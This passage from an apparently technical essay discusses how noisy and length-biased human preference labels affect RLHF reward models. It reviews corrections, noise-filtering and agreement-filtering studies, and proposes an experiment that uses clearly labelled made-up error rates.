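To let the lapse rate depend on difficulty, a developer needs some hard queries with known answers. Suppose people choose between a correct proof and one with a planted error, with a gap of 4. They are right 95% of the time when the proofs are short and 79% of the time when the proofs are long. Careful people would be right 98% of the time at that gap, so the lapse rates are about 7% and 40%. The developer can then correct the labels on other long proofs. If 65% of people prefer one long proof to another, the ordinary formula gives a gap of 0.6, while allowing for 40% random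 lapses gives 1.1.

This correction works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones and the lapses are random. It removes the bias from the estimated gap but cannot recover the lost information, so the estimate remains less precise than one from careful labels.

To correct for a preference for length, the developer has to add a separate term to the formula. Xing's result implies that the developer can't separate this term from quality using ordinary labels, and so has to vary length experimentally. Suppose two answers split people evenly, and adding padding to one of them raises its share to 60%. The padding is then worth about 0.4 on the reward model's scale, and the developer can subtract that amount in similar comparisons. But if people value the added text, the correction removes part of what they wanted.

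### Models that look for suspicious labels

Some recent methods let the chance of an error differ for every example without modeling its cause. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on labels for single answers. Their method compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out a chosen share of the labels, starting with those that fit worst.

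They tested it by reversing some labels in three datasets and measuring errors on untouched test data. The average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset, from 0.120 to 0.107 on another, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on the third. Every other method they tried had larger errors. But they created the wrong labels themselves, so the test doesn't show that the method can find the mistakes people make.

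Pan and colleagues also used an existing tool to look for suspicious human labels in public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48% in SHP. The two higher figures are hard to believe as error rates, because many careful labels on close pairs will contradict any prediction, as will labels from people with unusual tastes.

The method relies on correct labels being more consistent with one another than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when errors resemble a real pattern. Shared shortcuts produce such errors. If 70 people choose a longer, flawed proof and 30 find the mistake, the 30 correct labels look suspicious, and a method of this kind could remove them and make the bias worse.

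Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested how robust their method is to errors in labels that say which of two preferences is stronger. They used a program to reverse these labels, most often when the two preferences were almost equally strong. As the errors increased, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% for one version of the method and from 67.2% to 69.5% for the other. They suggest that the errors kept the model from learning too much from weak preferences.

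This is weak evidence that a reward model can tolerate bad answers to hard comparisons. The program reversed only the labels about strength and never changed which output had won. The errors also had no consistent direction and depended only on how close the two outputs were in quality, so the test left out pairs of proofs where one is much better but the difference is hard to see.

### Throwing out disputed pairs

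A simpler approach is to drop every pair that labelers disagree on. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tested this on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen by how much labelers agreed. The table shows how closely each model's scores matched experts' ratings of other summaries, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking.

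| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on a spread of agreement levels also predicted human choices best. Training only on high-agreement pairs worked well for factual consistency but less well for coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. Gooding and Mansoor warn that a model trained only on those pairs may learn superficial features. They suggest labeling easy pairs automatically and having people label the harder ones.

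Gooding and Mansoor chose the low-agreement pairs after people had voted, so the poor result for those pairs doesn't mean that active query selection will get bad labels. When 22 votes on a pair split 11 to 11, a vote picked at random is equally likely to favor either option. An algorithm that selects a pair before anyone votes doesn't have this problem, because the votes may turn out to be lopsided.

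Newer tests also give reasons to keep disputed pairs. ResponseRank improved its reward model by using agreement to rank the comparisons instead of discarding the ones with low agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences but doesn't show that this worked better than using all the preferences. Gao and colleagues did see large gains from dropping difficult pairs, but they used AI labels, and the gains may have occurred because the language models were too small to learn from those pairs.

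Filtering by agreement can also increase a shortcut's influence on the labels. In the earlier example, two people pick the longer output on 40% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. Before filtering, 57% of their labels are correct and 70% favor the longer output. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree, 62% of the remaining labels are correct, but 84% favor the longer output. A developer who checked only accuracy might conclude that the filter had worked, but the reward model would learn a stronger preference for length.

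### An experiment that would measure the link

No correction can make up for not knowing how much difficulty affects people's answers to the queries that an algorithm selects. An experiment could measure this directly:

1. Train a reward model on a first batch of labels. From one large pool of pairs, let an algorithm select some of the most informative and draw others at random.
2. Make a short and a padded version of every pair, as in the experiment proposed earlier for proofs, and tell labelers that only correctness counts.
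3. Randomly assign labelers to one version of each pair, shuffle the order of the outputs, and balance which output is longer. Record reading times, and repeat some queries later in reverse order.
4. Have experts review each short version without a time limit. They should not see the labels or know how the pair was chosen, and they should be able to call a tie. Planted errors in some pairs would show how reliable the experts are.

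The researchers would then count how often labelers chose an output that the experts judged worse. The results might look like these made-up error rates.

| | Short version | Padded version | Effect of the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Selected pairs | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The higher error rate on short selected pairs could only reflect that the answers in them are closer. Padding leaves that gap unchanged, so closeness can't explain the errors that padding adds. In this example, padding raises the error rate by 10 percentage points more on selected pairs than on random ones. Detecting a difference that large 80% of the time would take about 475 independent labels in each of the four groups, or 1,900 in total. Repeated labels from the same people or on the same pairs would add less information, so the real number would be higher.

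How long experts take to reach a verdict would show whether the selected pairs are naturally harder, and the share of errors that favor the longer output would show whether the errors are biased toward length. Because the definition of a feedback error depends on the labeler's own judgment, some labelers could answer again after reading the experts' notes on the facts, but not their verdicts.

With a larger set of labels, the researchers could also train reward models on the selected and random pairs, once with the labelers' answers and once with the experts'. If selected pairs beat random pairs only with expert labels, the labelers' errors are canceling the benefit of active selection. If selected pairs do no better even with expert labels, the problem is the selection method or what the reward model can learn.
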